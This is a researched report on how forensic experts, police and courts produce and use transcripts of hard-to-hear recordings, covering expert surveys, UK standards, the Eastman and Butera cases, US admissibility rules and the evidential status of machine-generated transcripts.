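Lawyers and police usually go to an expert because a recording is hard to make out, the two sides disagree about the words, or the court wants an independent transcript. The expert listens through closed headphones, which keep out other noise, and uses software that can repeat, slow down or amplify a short stretch of sound. The software also displays a spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at each pitch changes over time, which can help identify individual speech sounds.

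Some experts reduce the noise or filter the recording before they transcribe it. This is risky because enhancement can make wrong words more believable. Several who enhance recordings told Harrington and Rhodes that they still work mainly from the original.

The transcriber normally starts with a blind transcription, a first draft written without the case facts or anyone else's version of the words. In some laboratories a colleague acts as "information manager", so that the transcriber does not see everything the police or lawyers have sent. The transcriber replays a sentence, a word or even part of a word repeatedly and writes down, in ordinary spelling, what they hear.

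The expert then writes more drafts, often on different days. One practitioner described returning to a draft the next morning and wondering how anyone could have heard those words in the recording.

A second transcriber then joins in one of two ways. In parallel drafting, each person transcribes the recording without seeing the other's version, and they then merge the results. In sequential drafting, the second person corrects the first person's draft. Parallel drafting takes more work, but disagreement between two independent drafts is a good sign that a passage is unclear.

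Many experts use a method called linear sequential unmasking, in which they learn some facts about the case after completing the blind drafts. Someone who learns that a recording comes from an aircraft cockpit, for example, may recognise technical terms that made no sense before. The expert records each new fact and when it arrived, so a lawyer can check whether a phrase appeared only after somebody hinted at it. In a case like the "pact" murder, the information manager might release the names of the people in the house but not the theory that two of them had planned the killing.

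In the finished transcript, plain text usually means the transcriber is fully confident. Brackets mark doubtful words, so "good (night/might)" means the last word could be either. An ellipsis or a label such as "unintelligible" marks speech that nobody could make out, and some experts add the number of syllables they can hear. An accompanying report explains the limits of the recording and the transcript.

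The whole process generally takes weeks or months, so a late request for an expert can delay a trial.

### What the survey of experts found

Harrington and Rhodes surveyed 28 forensic practitioners between September 2021 and September 2022, recruiting them partly through the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. Twenty-four worked mainly in Europe, eight of them in Britain.

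| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How many people work on a transcript? | One: 8; two: 12; three: 7; four or more: 1 |
| How many drafts do they make? | One: 4; two or three: 12; four or five: 7; six or more: 5 |
| How do teams draft? | In parallel: 13; sequentially: 7 |
| Could cognitive bias play a significant role? | Yes: 24; no: 4 |
| Does software transcribe any of the speech? | Yes: 0; no: 28 |

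Harrington later told the House of Lords that all the experts produce multiple drafts, but four of them said they typically produce only one. All four work alone, so there is no other person's transcript to check theirs against for mistakes.

The answers about software may be out of date. The survey closed in the month that OpenAI released Whisper, and experts may have tried newer systems since.

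Practitioners seem to have become more careful about police transcripts. In a survey that Rhodes reported in 2016, about 20% of the 26 respondents consulted existing transcripts from the start. In the later survey, only one of 28 did. The two groups may have included different people, and both surveys relied on experts' accounts of their own habits. The later survey was anonymous, so several answers could have come from the same laboratory.

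### Where experts disagree

Experts disagree mainly about how much a transcriber should know about the case. Some never look at case information, so that they can tell a court their transcript is impartial. Others argue that people cannot understand speech from sound alone, so a transcriber without this information will miss words that an informed listener could correctly recognise.

Both sides have a point, and staged release is a reasonable compromise, but it works only if someone chooses the right facts to release. Harrington and Rhodes found no research on which kinds of information help experts and which mislead them. About half of the experts who receive a police transcript read it after their blind drafts, and the rest never read it. Reading it late could help an expert correct the spelling of a street name, but it could also make the expert hear an incriminating phrase.

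Cost probably affects the choice between parallel and sequential drafting. About 85% of the practitioners who preferred parallel drafting had links to European government laboratories, while about 70% of those who preferred sequential drafting had links to independent ones. Private laboratories compete on price, and sequential drafting, in which one person checks another's work, probably lets them charge less.

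Experts also disagree about whether to include doubtful words. Two of the 28 leave them out. One respondent pointed out that a bracketed phrase primes a juror who reads it while listening just as much as an unbracketed one. Another practitioner said that readers ignore the brackets and choose whichever alternative suits their view of the case. If so, a transcript that clearly marks doubtful words could still mislead a jury.

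There is little evidence that the expert method produces accurate transcripts. The best test in Harrington's review came from Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office in 2012. Researchers there recorded the same speech with a good microphone and a poor one, so they knew the correct words. Experts made significantly fewer errors than other employees, and experts in groups did better than experts working alone. But the test included only seven experts working alone and two groups, one of two people and one of three.

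Expert transcripts can also differ a great deal. In an experiment described in *A Framework for Deciding How to Create and Evaluate Transcripts* (Fraser, 2022), eight expert transcribers produced eight substantially different versions of the same indistinct recording, so at most one could have been completely right.

Harrington and Rhodes want more tests with two microphones, partly because experience alone may not make anyone more accurate. An expert who never learns what the speakers really said can repeat the same mistake for years. It is also unclear what score an expert should need to pass. Beating untrained listeners would be a low standard if both groups got most of the words wrong.

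### Matching a transcript to its purpose

Fraser compares a transcript to a map, which leaves out most of the landscape and is useful only if it contains what its reader needs. Her framework divides transcription into three stages: making the recording, writing the transcript and using it. At each stage, people decide what matters, and anything they lose is unavailable later.

Important factors in the recording stage include the equipment, any later processing and the way people speak. Friends in a car leave sentences unfinished and refer to things they can both see, so a stranger may misunderstand them even when the sound is good. In the writing stage, Fraser separates the skill of transcribing from the ability to hear the words, because a trained typist can still mishear a phrase and write down the wrong one. She also asks who evaluates the transcript and what they compare it with. The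 last stage depends on who reads the transcript, what they want from it and whether they understand its symbols.

She applies the framework to several kinds of transcript, mainly in Australia and Britain:

| | Court hearing | Police interview | Covert recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Formal, with one person speaking at a time | Fairly formal, usually intelligible | Informal, often unintelligible without help |
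| Usual transcriber | Accredited court transcriber | Police typist or agency | Investigating police officer |
| Check | Judges and lawyers who were present | Lawyers, who often skip it | Lawyers who listen with the transcript in front of them |
| Use | Official record | Case preparation and evidence | Helping jurors to hear the words |

This comparison explains why a method that works for court hearings, where the people who check the record were present, can fail for a recording from a bugged car.

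Fraser concludes that the biggest problem with covert recordings is that lawyers and judges evaluate police transcripts by listening with the suggested words in mind. She also considers it far from ideal that police officers write the transcripts, but replacing the officer with an expert would leave the bigger problem in place, because lawyers would evaluate the expert's transcript in the same way. She wants an independent process that either gives the court a reliable transcript or certifies that the recording cannot be reliably transcribed.

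Fraser's framework is good at showing where errors can enter, but it is not a tested procedure. It doesn't specify how many drafts to make or how clear a recording has to be. Fraser calls for research that follows a transcript through to the jury, because jurors may understand it quite differently from what the expert intended.

### Which standards are compulsory

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator has a compulsory Code of Practice under a 2021 Act of Parliament. The Code lists expert transcription as a forensic activity called "questioned content analysis". But when Harrington gave evidence in 2025, experts doing this work did not have to comply with the Code. They could give a court a transcript without first proving that they were competent or that their method worked.

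That still appears to be the position in late 2026. According to Digital Forensics Magazine (2026), version 2 of the Code marks speech and audio analysis for future regulation. Version 2 was still current in August, according to the *Template for the readiness review against the Forensic Science Regulator milestone requirements* (2026), which UKAS, the national accreditation body, uses to assess forensic units.

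Practitioners carrying out activities subject to the Code must declare in every report whether they complied with it. FCN (2026), guidance from the police's Forensic Capability Network, confirms that this applies to defence as well as prosecution experts. Transcription experts have no such duty, so a court may not learn whether they followed the Code. Harrington encourages them to follow it voluntarily, since it covers training, checking, bias and the testing of methods.

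The Forensic Science Regulator's earlier guidance had stricter written requirements on accreditation. The government first published *Speech and audio forensic services* in 2016 as an appendix to the regulator's older, non-statutory *Codes of Practice and Conduct*. Under a later issue of the appendix, laboratories were to obtain accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 for any testing. The statutory Code has since replaced the appendix but does not yet make accreditation compulsory for this work.

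ISO/IEC 17025 is a general standard for the competence of testing laboratories, so it does not explain how to transcribe speech. The old appendix also allowed laboratories to use ISO/IEC 27037 for guidance, but that standard covers how to collect and preserve digital evidence, not how to hear a recording correctly. The regulator's 2020 guidance on cognitive bias is more relevant to transcription because it recommends linear sequential unmasking.

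Britain has no national guidance on how experts should produce a transcript, and no formal qualification for doing so. The University of York's master's-level course in forensic speech science is the closest thing to training, but it does not certify its graduates for casework. Many experts complete a doctorate and then learn on the job.

Police employees have even less to guide them. Harrington knew of no national guidance for those who transcribe recordings such as body-camera footage. Experts who see their transcripts report that only some include times and speakers' names, and that some summarise the speech instead of transcribing it.

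### The House of Lords inquiry

Haworth told the Public Services Committee in September 2025 that there were no national standards for police interview transcripts either. In one force, an officer had told a typist not to use question marks, so she stopped, and so did everyone who later joined her group. Typists elsewhere in the force were horrified when they found out. Other typists put a question mark after everything an officer said, which could turn an accusation into a question.

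Haworth also found a police force in which possibly nobody was checking the transcripts. The typists sent them to officers with a note asking for a check, but they had also signed statements that the transcripts were accurate, so the officers thought they were not allowed to change them.

Tompkinson recommended that all police forces lay out and check transcripts in the same way. He thought decent headphones and playback software for typists would be a better investment than AI. Fraser supported national standards but warned that researchers should test them first, because even a consistently applied standard can be bad.

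It is not obvious who could impose such standards. Haworth raised the problem with contacts at the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police, and at the association of elected police commissioners. She found that neither body was responsible for it.

The Public Services Committee (2025) wrote to Sarah Jones, the policing minister, on 2 December. Its recommendations included official trials of AI transcription in a few police forces. The government replied on 10 February in *Letter from Sarah Jones MP To Baroness Morris* (2026), which the committee published on 25 February.

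Six days before that reply, Katz (2026), a government whip in the House of Lords, wrote to another peer about police use of AI. He promised that the £115 million national programme would ensure tools were "rigorously tested before operational use". That promise would be stronger if the government defined what a tool had to do to pass the tests.

### A safety case for one defined use

Harrington told the House of Lords that police need a set method for using speech recognition, based on research and proven to be reliable. That proof could take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a tool is safe for one defined use. The claim "this software is accurate" would be too vague to test, so the safety case would need a claim specific enough to prove wrong, such as "officers can use this software's corrected drafts to summarise interviews without changing what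 suspects admitted or denied".

Using software is easier to justify for police interviews, where the recordings are usually fairly clear and the police know who was in the room. Harrington thinks software may have a place there, producing a first draft within a managed process. But the recordings can also pick up typing and rustling bags, and suspects may whisper, shout or talk over the officer. Harrington has seen software leave out overlapping speech that a person could easily hear.

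Showing that the software is safe to use for interviews would therefore require results for individual speakers as well as an average. In one of Harrington's tests, a West Yorkshire speaker said "it's a bit cut and chop with staff", and the software wrote "it's bitter cutting chocolate stuff". A typist would probably notice that error. It is harder to show that typists also correct plausible errors, such as a missing "not", and the low correction rate in the York experiment suggests that police cannot assume they do.

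The case would also have to cover what happens when the software performs badly. A police force might send any interview with a strong accent, a lot of overlapping speech or a disputed answer to a typist who has not seen the machine's version. The force would also need to repeat its tests after each software update, because a new version can make different mistakes.

The same evidence would not justify using the software on body-camera recordings. Harrington recommends extreme caution with these, because the important words often come from people far from the microphone. The safety case would have to include tests with street noise, distant voices and new people arriving partway through. It would also have to show how often the software attributed one person's words to another, and how often it wrote words when nobody was speaking.

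The evidence needed in a safety case depends as much on the intended use as on the recording. A safety case for searching body-camera footage would have to include a measure of how many relevant recordings the search missed. Proving who said what would require much stronger evidence.

Harrington told the House of Lords that AI currently had no place in transcribing very poor recordings. Some of her evidence came from systems tested in 2022, and newer ones cope better with noise. But error rates on police radio were still above 30% in 2026, so it would be hard to show that AI transcripts are safe to use as evidence.

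### Deciding which recordings need an expert

Experts cannot transcribe every recording that the police collect, so Harrington proposes a clear definition of which recordings need an expert and a standard way of sorting recordings early in a case. She would reserve independent checking for cases in which the words play a significant part.

Some laboratories already use parallel drafting only for the disputed or very unclear sections of a recording, and have one person transcribe the clearer speech and another check it. Suppose that five minutes of an hour-long recording are both unclear and important. Expert work on those five minutes would take about 5 to 8 hours. If the other 55 minutes took the usual 4 to 10 hours per hour of speech, the total would be roughly 9 to 18 hours. Treating the whole recording as unclear would take 60 to 100.

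Combining these proposals with the evidence on software would give a scheme something like this:

| | The words are unlikely to matter | The words may affect the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear recording | Machine transcript for searching | Trained transcriber and an independent check |
| Unclear recording | Keep the audio and note that it has no reliable transcript | Blind transcription by experts, or a finding that nobody can transcribe it reliably |

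For cases that police staff handle themselves, Harrington wants transcribers to be trained, independent of the investigation and, at least at first, unaware of the facts. This would be much cheaper than hiring experts, and a force could start by giving an unclear recording to a typist who has not worked on the case.

Fraser suggests an even cheaper measure for interviews. Typists could note in the margin where the talk became emotional, ambiguous or otherwise more than a simple exchange of information, so that busy lawyers would know which parts to play. She says researchers would need to test this, and it would not help with a passage that the typist had confidently misheard.

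People who have read a transcript tend to misjudge how poor the recording is, so whoever sorts the recordings should listen before reading anything. Importance is harder to judge than quality, because nobody may know a muffled sentence matters until someone has transcribed it. If detectives choose the passages, they may send the apparent confession to an expert and overlook an unclear denial two minutes later. Letting the defence nominate passages too would reduce that risk, but only after it had received the recording.

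It is also unclear how bad a recording has to be before it needs an expert. Harrington (2026), in *Transcription in noise*, is studying how untrained listeners' errors change as noise increases, which could help police set a threshold. But noise alone would not be enough to decide who should transcribe a recording. The practitioners in the survey rated their experience with a speaker's accent as almost as important as sound quality, so a typist who does not know the accent might need to pass on a recording that another typist would find easy.

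## Admissibility in Australia and England

Courts in Australia and England let jurors read a transcript of an indistinct recording even if no expert wrote it. In Australia, a police officer on the case usually writes the transcript. In England, the barristers try to agree on the wording, and the judge decides any disputes they cannot settle. Neither country's courts appear to have ruled on a machine transcript of a covert recording, so the existing rules are the best guide to how a judge would treat one.

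### The recording is the evidence

The leading Australian case is *Butera v Director of Public Prosecutions (Victoria)*, which the High Court decided in 1987. The prosecution relied on an indistinct covert recording in languages other than English, and its translators produced competing versions. The trial judge gave the jurors written translations, which he let them take into the jury room. A majority of the High Court held that he was entitled to do so.

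Three of the judges explained the rule in a joint judgment, which the Federal Court of Australia quoted in a 1997 murder appeal, *Eastman v The Queen*. The prosecution proves what people said by playing the recording, and a transcript is only a record of what somebody heard on it. Jurors may use the transcript to help them make out the words, but not "as a substitute for the tape" if they are not satisfied that it matches what they heard. A short, clear recording normally needs no transcript.

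Wilson and Garner explain in *Evidence of Tape Recordings* that another judge, Justice Dawson, went further and regarded a transcript as secondary evidence of what was on the tape, but only if somebody testified that it was faithful to the recording. Under his approach, the transcript itself is some evidence of the words even if jurors cannot hear them on the tape, whereas under the joint judgment those jurors would have no evidence of them.

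Australia's Evidence Act 1995 moved towards Dawson's position. Section 48 lets a party prove the contents of a recording with a document that "is or purports to be a transcript". In *Eastman*, however, the Federal Court thought a transcript should remain an aid whenever there was doubt or disagreement about its accuracy.

### How police officers became experts

The translators in *Butera* had a recognised skill. The idea that a police officer could become an expert by listening came from the New Zealand drug case *R v Menzies*. *The development of legal procedures for using a transcript* (Fraser, 2021) traces how the idea spread to Australia.

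The jurors in *Menzies* could not understand the covert recordings after hearing them twice. The trial judge at first refused to give them the police transcript because judges did not regard writing down English speech as a matter for experts, and police officers could normally testify only to facts, not opinions. He then listened with the transcript in front of him and found it so helpful that he changed his mind. He told the jurors to check it against the recordings, using ticks for the parts they agreed with and crosses for the parts they did not.

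In 1982 the New Zealand Court of Appeal approved the use of a police transcript, reasoning that someone who had played the tapes repeatedly could be a "temporary expert", qualified "ad hoc". The Australian High Court quoted this passage with approval in *Butera*, although that case involved no police transcript.

In 1995 a jury convicted David Eastman of murdering Colin Winchester, an assistant commissioner of the Australian Federal Police. The police had bugged Eastman's flat and recorded him talking when he was alone. Two prosecution transcribers spent thousands of hours on the tapes, and in *Eastman* the Federal Court accepted that this had made them ad hoc experts. The jurors learned one transcriber's interpretation before they heard the recordings, then listened with his transcript in front of them. Eastman's lawyers argued that the jury should have listened unaided first, but the court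 thought that this would have been "a largely pointless exercise" because the recordings were so poor.

Both sides also called phonetics experts, but the jury heard their opinions only after following the police version. According to Fraser, all the experts disagreed substantially with the police. They had made their own transcripts by editing the police one, which was normal practice at the time. During the trial, one of them began to suspect that this had influenced what he heard. He told the court, but it dismissed his concern. The experts also disagreed with each other, so their opinions looked no better than anyone else's. Where they agreed with the police, the judges took this as support for the whole police transcript.

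An inquiry reported in 2014 that flaws in other forensic evidence had caused a miscarriage of justice. Eastman left prison after 19 years, and a jury acquitted him at a retrial in 2018. Fraser writes that preparations for the retrial showed that the original police transcripts were highly misleading, and she calls this "incontrovertible" evidence that the procedures fail.

That is too strong, because the retrial judge made no such finding and the 2014 inquiry had upheld the use of the transcripts. But the prosecution's own new transcripts, prepared with care to avoid priming, omitted many of the explicitly incriminating passages. This is good evidence that the first jury read words the prosecution's experts could no longer support.

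Most Australian states and territories now have similar evidence laws. Section 79 of these laws allows opinion evidence from a person with specialised knowledge based on "training, study or experience". It does not mention police transcribers, but courts rely on the earlier cases to treat repeated listening as a way of gaining such knowledge.

### Testing the safeguards

*Acoustic injustice* (Fraser and Loakes, 2020) describes the steps that are supposed to stop a bad police transcript from misleading a jury. The defence checks the transcript, the judge listens to the recording if there is a dispute, the jury may receive competing versions, and the judge tells jurors to trust their own ears. Each step depends on someone comparing the transcript with the recording, but the priming experiments found that people cannot tell whether they hear a phrase because it is in the recording or because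 they have read it.

Defence lawyers have an advantage over others who check a transcript because their client may have taken part in the conversation, but this can count against the client. Fraser says the *Eastman* appeal endorsed the idea that a defendant who thinks the transcript is wrong should easily be able to supply the right words, and that failing to do so supports the police version. She objects that the prosecution has to prove its evidence.

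It was also a hard test for Eastman to pass. He received the transcripts about three years after the police made the recordings, and his lawyers suggested that he might have been asleep during some of them. The Federal Court thought the recordings should help refresh his memory. But a defendant who listens to them while reading the police transcript may "remember" the officer's words.

When the two sides cannot agree on a transcript, the judge listens to the recording at a voir dire and can exclude misleading passages. French and Fraser cite four Australian cases in which the courts found that a transcript was wrong before a jury saw it. In New Zealand, judges excluded the disputed phrase from David Bain's retrial after his lawyer argued that, "once told, the jury will then hear the words", according to the Courts of New Zealand's *David Cullen Bain v The Queen*.

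Those judges had expert evidence that the words were wrong or doubtful, and a judge who relies on listening alone is in a much weaker position. The trial judge in *Eastman* said the recordings were "not difficult to comprehend with the benefit of the transcripts", but that he could make out the words without them only in "some rare cases". He admitted the transcripts, although a wrong transcript could also have led him to hear the words it contained.

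McMahon and Fraser describe a more recent and more cautious ruling, *DPP v Roberts*, made in Victoria in 2021 before the retrial of a man accused of murdering two police officers. An outside agency had prepared the transcripts and detectives had then amended them. Two British forensic linguists warned that knowledge of the case might have affected what the detectives heard. Justice Kaye doubted that the transcripts should count as expert evidence, gave them "particularly limited weight" and listened to the relevant recordings himself. This reduced the influence of the police version, but the outcome still depended on what one person heard after learning which words were in dispute.

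If the judge finds nothing specifically misleading, the jury may receive both sides' transcripts and choose between them. A second version does not reliably undo the effect of the first, as Fraser and Kinoshita found with students. This procedure also gives the defence little help when its expert thinks a passage is too poor to transcribe, because the expert can then offer the jury only a reason to doubt the police's wording, with no alternative to it.

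Finally, the judge instructs the jury on how to use the transcript. Queensland Courts' *Tape Recordings, Transcripts and Exhibits* (2022), a guide for judges, suggests telling jurors that if they hear something different from the transcript, they "should act on what you have heard, not on the transcript". This should work for errors that jurors notice, but not when a wrong phrase in the transcript has changed what they hear.

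The guide recommends the opposite for translations. Jurors who know the language must accept the interpreter's version, so that all jurors act on the same evidence. For recordings in English, the guide says that preparing a transcript requires no expertise.

Judges may let jurors take the transcript into the jury room, especially when the recording is long or hard to hear. A Queensland judge allowed this in 2018, partly because the jurors had been writing notes on their copies during the trial. The arrangement is practical, but jurors are then likely to have the transcript in front of them whenever they replay the recording.

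### The case for replacing ad hoc experts

Peter French, a forensic speech scientist, once testified in Australian courts in support of using police transcribers. He was probably the Dr French who checked the transcripts for the prosecution in *Eastman*. By 2018 he had changed his mind, because of research on how expectations affect hearing and because he had repeatedly seen police transcripts containing incriminating words that were demonstrably wrong.

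French and Fraser argue that officers make out more of a recording because they know the case, not because they have listened for longer. Some of what they know, such as a suspect's past, may be information the jury is not allowed to hear. If it influences how an officer transcribes a phrase, it can reach the jury through the transcript, and no lawyer can object to it because nobody can see it there.

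A very poor recording has been compared to a smudged fingerprint. When experts find a print inconclusive, courts do not ask detectives whose print they think it is and then leave the jury to decide. The comparison suits speech that nobody can transcribe reliably, but it is less fair when an officer's knowledge helps to identify real words, because no such knowledge could restore the missing lines of a fingerprint.

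As an alternative, sixteen prominent linguists signed a proposal for a team of transcribers, trained by linguists, who would work for the police or another public body but have no contact with investigations. The transcribers would start with as little information as possible. Investigators could contribute what they know but would not control the transcript, which the team would produce before the case entered the trial process.

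French and Fraser reject two simpler solutions. One is to give jurors no transcript, but they might then hear almost nothing, or imagine far more than the recording contains. The other is to encourage the defence to hire more experts, which would not be enough because Australia has few specialists and courts would still treat their opinions as alternatives to the police version.

Courts follow the present practice partly because jurors decide the facts and judges assume that anyone who speaks English can understand recorded English. In *Menzies*, the judges also worried about the "inordinate time" that replaying long tapes would take. The Federal Court added in *Eastman* that jurors can test a transcript by playing the tape, but cannot check what an eyewitness saw.

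That last point is persuasive only for clear speech. Jurors could still make the final decision if an independent team wrote the transcript, so respect for the jury's role is not a reason to prefer a police transcript.

Cost is a more serious objection. French and Fraser do not estimate what their service would cost, and transcribing unclear speech is slow. However, the service would have to cover only the recordings that parties use at trial, which are a small part of what police collect.

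Judges have shown some interest in reform. In 2017, Australia's national linguistics organisations asked the judiciary to review its procedures. Two years later, four judges met linguists, police and prosecutors, acknowledged that the concerns were valid and recommended further investigation. McMahon and Fraser report that a working group set up by the Supreme Court of Victoria was considering the issue in 2023.

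### Agreed and disputed transcripts in England

English courts have long accepted recordings as evidence. In *Regina v Maqsud Ali* (1965), the court saw no difference in principle between a tape recording and a photograph. It also did not object to jurors having a properly proved transcript, as long as they based their decision on what they heard. Australia adopted a similar rule in *Butera*.

In practice, barristers settle most of the transcript's wording. Harpreet Sandhu and Sam Skinner explained the process to the Public Services Committee in September 2025. When a vulnerable witness gives a recorded interview, the Crown Prosecution Service usually sends the recording to an outside company for transcription. A prosecution lawyer can then watch the video with the transcript, and barristers on both sides do the same before the trial.

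Skinner said that the most common difficulty is a passage marked "inaudible". The barristers can often work out what the witness said, and they amend the transcript by agreement. If they cannot agree, the judge decides, normally in open court. Skinner said that such disputes arise every week, although they usually concern only one or two points.

Agreement between the barristers saves time, but it does not show that the words are right. Both have read the surrounding transcript and know what the case is about before they fill in an inaudible passage. Because they have opposing interests, they should scrutinise a phrase that harms one side more closely than one that seems unimportant. But if both hear the same wrong words, the judge has no dispute to resolve.

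Lawyers in magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious cases, may not check at all. Fiona Rutherford, chief executive of the law reform charity Justice, told the committee that a prosecutor there might have to prepare 15 cases, of which perhaps three would go ahead. She did not think it practical to check each one in the same way.

In England, if a witness's recording is hard to follow, jurors can read the transcript as they listen. They then hand it back so that the recorded evidence does not gain an advantage over live testimony. This gives them less opportunity to reread the transcript than the Australian practice does, but the transcript may already have influenced what they heard.

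The barristers mostly described interviews, where the police know who is in the room. In covert recordings, the parties may also disagree about who is speaking, and English courts have accepted several kinds of witness on that question. In *Regina v Robb* (1991), the court admitted a phonetician's opinion as expert evidence and police officers' recognition of a voice as evidence of fact. A judge can still exclude prosecution evidence under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act if it would make the trial unfair.

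*R v Flynn and St John*, a 2008 judgment published by The National Archives, involved a covert recording from a van before an attempted robbery. Four officers said they recognised the defendants' voices. According to the case summary *Flynn and Another, Regina v*, the Court of Appeal gave detailed guidance on accepting and using such evidence.

In 2010 the same court allowed translators to identify voices in recordings even though they had kept no records of how they compared the voices. According to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* (2010), the court held that the missing records affected the weight of the evidence but not its admissibility. If a judge applied the same reasoning to a transcript, jurors could receive it even if nobody had recorded the number of drafts or what the transcriber knew. The defence could criticise these gaps but would lack the information needed to show that they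 had caused a mistake.

### Who could vouch for a machine transcript

Software cannot be an ad hoc expert, because section 79 of the Australian Act applies to the opinions of a person, and a program cannot take an oath or be cross-examined. But section 48 does not require a person to have written the transcript, so a prosecutor could argue that a machine's output "purports to be a transcript" and is admissible. The defence could then ask the judge to exclude it under section 137, which applies when the risk of unfair prejudice outweighs the value of the evidence.

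The prosecutor might also rely on section 146, under which the court presumes that a device produced a particular result if devices of that kind ordinarily do so when used properly, unless evidence raises a doubt. The presumption makes sense for a machine that prints the time of a phone call, but it would be hard to apply to speech recognition on poor recordings, where errors are common.

Comparing a machine-generated transcript to the mechanical copies of a tape discussed in *Butera* could mislead a court. The High Court readily accepted such copies but limited when witnesses could describe a tape's contents from memory. Wilson and Garner justify the difference on the ground that copying carries a negligible risk of error, while memory carries a considerable one. That reason for trusting a copied tape does not apply to speech recognition, which is also mechanical but has to interpret the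 sound.

If a court followed Dawson's requirement, somebody would have to testify that the machine transcript was faithful to the recording. The possible witnesses could say very different things:

| Witness | What they could say | What they could not say |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who corrected the machine's draft | "I played the recording and heard these words" | Whether they would have heard the words without the draft |
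| Independent transcriber who listened before seeing the draft | What they heard unaided, and where the machine differed | What people said in passages that nobody can make out |
| Phonetics expert | How well the sounds support each version | That a plausible version must be correct |
| Engineer from the software company | How the system works and how it performed in tests | What the people on this recording said |

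The officer is the most likely choice, because police already check and sign transcripts. The court would then rely on the officer's hearing, and might treat the result as an ordinary police transcript. Unless the police disclosed that software was used, the defence would not know to ask whether a disputed phrase began as a machine error.

An independent transcriber would be a better witness, because they could testify to what they heard without having seen the machine's transcript. The police would need to keep the original output and every later version so that the defence could see who or what introduced each phrase.

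### Court directions on generative AI

The Supreme Court of New South Wales introduced rules on generative AI in February 2025. The District Court's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopted them from the same day, and the Local Court's *Practice Note* did so from January 2026. The rules therefore apply at every level of criminal trial in the state.

Their definition of generative AI resembles Utah's, and both could cover modern speech recognition. However, the rules appear to exempt software that only transcribes and does not otherwise create substantive content, so a machine transcript of a covert recording probably falls outside them. The exemption is reasonable for clear dictation but harder to justify when software generates its own words for an unintelligible passage.

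The rules are stricter about what witnesses write. *AI in the Courtroom*, a legal blog, explains that nobody may use generative AI to draft affidavits, witness statements or other material meant to reflect a witness's evidence. An officer could not ask a chatbot to write a statement vouching for a transcript but might, oddly, be able to write the statement personally and attach a machine-generated transcript.

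The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Gen AI* requires lawyers to verify references to evidence in written submissions, including evidence in transcripts, and forbids them from using generative AI to do so. This check should catch quotations that do not appear in the transcript, but not errors in the transcript itself.

Victoria's rules are more general. Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria* reports that people remain responsible for the documents they file, even if they used AI. Separate guidelines allow judges some AI assistance, but not as a substitute for reading or listening to the evidence. A judge who follows them would have to listen to a disputed recording but could read the transcript first.

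In England, Skinner told the Public Services Committee that courts already use AI to check word-for-word transcripts, and that barristers check the results again. He was sceptical about using AI to write transcripts without first testing it properly around the country, because he had seen no evidence that it could write them reliably.

In April 2025 the Australian High Court decided *The King v ZT*, a murder case in which the main evidence was alleged admissions in intercepted phone calls and police interviews. LSJ's *High Court July 2025* (2025) reports that the jury heard the recordings and that the High Court allowed an appeal from the state's Court of Criminal Appeal. The case did not concern speech recognition, but the keywords in the High Court of Australia's *The King v ZT* (2025) include "transcript", "tone of voice" and "natural advantages of the jury".

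According to Dundas Lawyers, an Australian judge held in *Ba v Sterling Parts*, a 2026 employment case, that anyone who relies on AI-generated material is responsible for its accuracy. If that principle were applied to a transcript, the party relying on it would be responsible for any errors, but the court would still need a way to find them.

The closest ruling on machine transcripts comes from Canada. *Appeal tossed over AI-faked transcript* (Schmitz, 2026) reports that the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal threw out an appeal by a man who represented himself and used uncertified AI transcripts of his trial. The opposing lawyers checked the transcripts and found several inaccuracies. However, transcripts of court proceedings are much easier to check than transcripts of covert recordings.

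## Admissibility in the United States

Federal courts let jurors read a transcript while they listen to a recording. No federal rule deals specifically with transcripts written by software. A committee of judges and lawyers has proposed a rule on AI evidence, Rule 707, but it is not in force. Even if the courts adopt it, it probably won't cover a transcript that jurors use only to follow the audio.

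### Poor recordings and disputed transcripts

As in Australia and England, the recording is the evidence, and the transcript usually just helps people follow it. Trial judges have wide discretion over both. Under a test from *Monroe v. United States*, a 1956 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., a judge can admit a partly inaudible recording unless so much of it is unintelligible that the whole recording is untrustworthy.

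That test suits a whole recording better than a single phrase. A judge could easily admit an hour-long recording with 50 clear minutes, although the case may depend on a whisper in the other ten. When most of a recording is inaudible, the transcript has more influence. In *United States v. Robinson* (1983), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that jurors given a transcript of inaudible tapes may come to treat the transcript as the evidence.

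Lawyers often disagree about the words. In *United States v. Devous* (1985), the Tenth Circuit, whose area includes Oklahoma, recommended three ways of dealing with this, in order of preference:

1. The prosecution and defence agree on one transcript.
2. The judge compares the transcript with the recording before trial and decides whether it is accurate.
3. The jury receives both sides' transcripts and decides which is more accurate.

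All three allow priming, because the lawyers, judge or jurors may read a proposed wording before they decide what they hear. A judge could reduce this risk by listening to the disputed passage and writing down the words before reading either transcript, but the *Devous* guidelines do not require this.

### The rules a machine transcript would meet

Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires a party to authenticate evidence by offering enough proof for a jury to find that it is what the party claims. For a transcript, the question is usually whether it accurately records the conversation. Under *Devous*, testimony from the transcriber or a participant in the conversation is enough.

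Software cannot testify, and the people in a covert recording are often defendants, whom the prosecution cannot force to testify. An undercover officer or informant who was present could confirm what was said. Otherwise, the prosecution would probably call the officer who checked the machine-generated transcript.

Authentication is not a demanding test. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a stolen-mail case, in its May agenda book. A woman had hidden an Apple AirTag tracking device in an envelope and followed it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had tested it by mailing one to her brother, and the appeals court accepted her evidence.

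By the same reasoning, an officer might try to authenticate a machine transcript by testifying that the software had worked well on an earlier recording. Such testimony should carry much less weight than the AirTag test. A tracker that can locate one envelope can probably locate another, but software that transcribes a clear interview may fail completely on a conversation in a moving car.

Some judges have asked for more proof that machine-processed evidence is reliable. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages. The defence argued that European police had used several programs, probably including AI, to decrypt and organise them. The prosecution had only a certificate that the files came from a storage device holding data collected by European police. The judge found this insufficient because it did not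 establish where the information came from or whether it was reliable.

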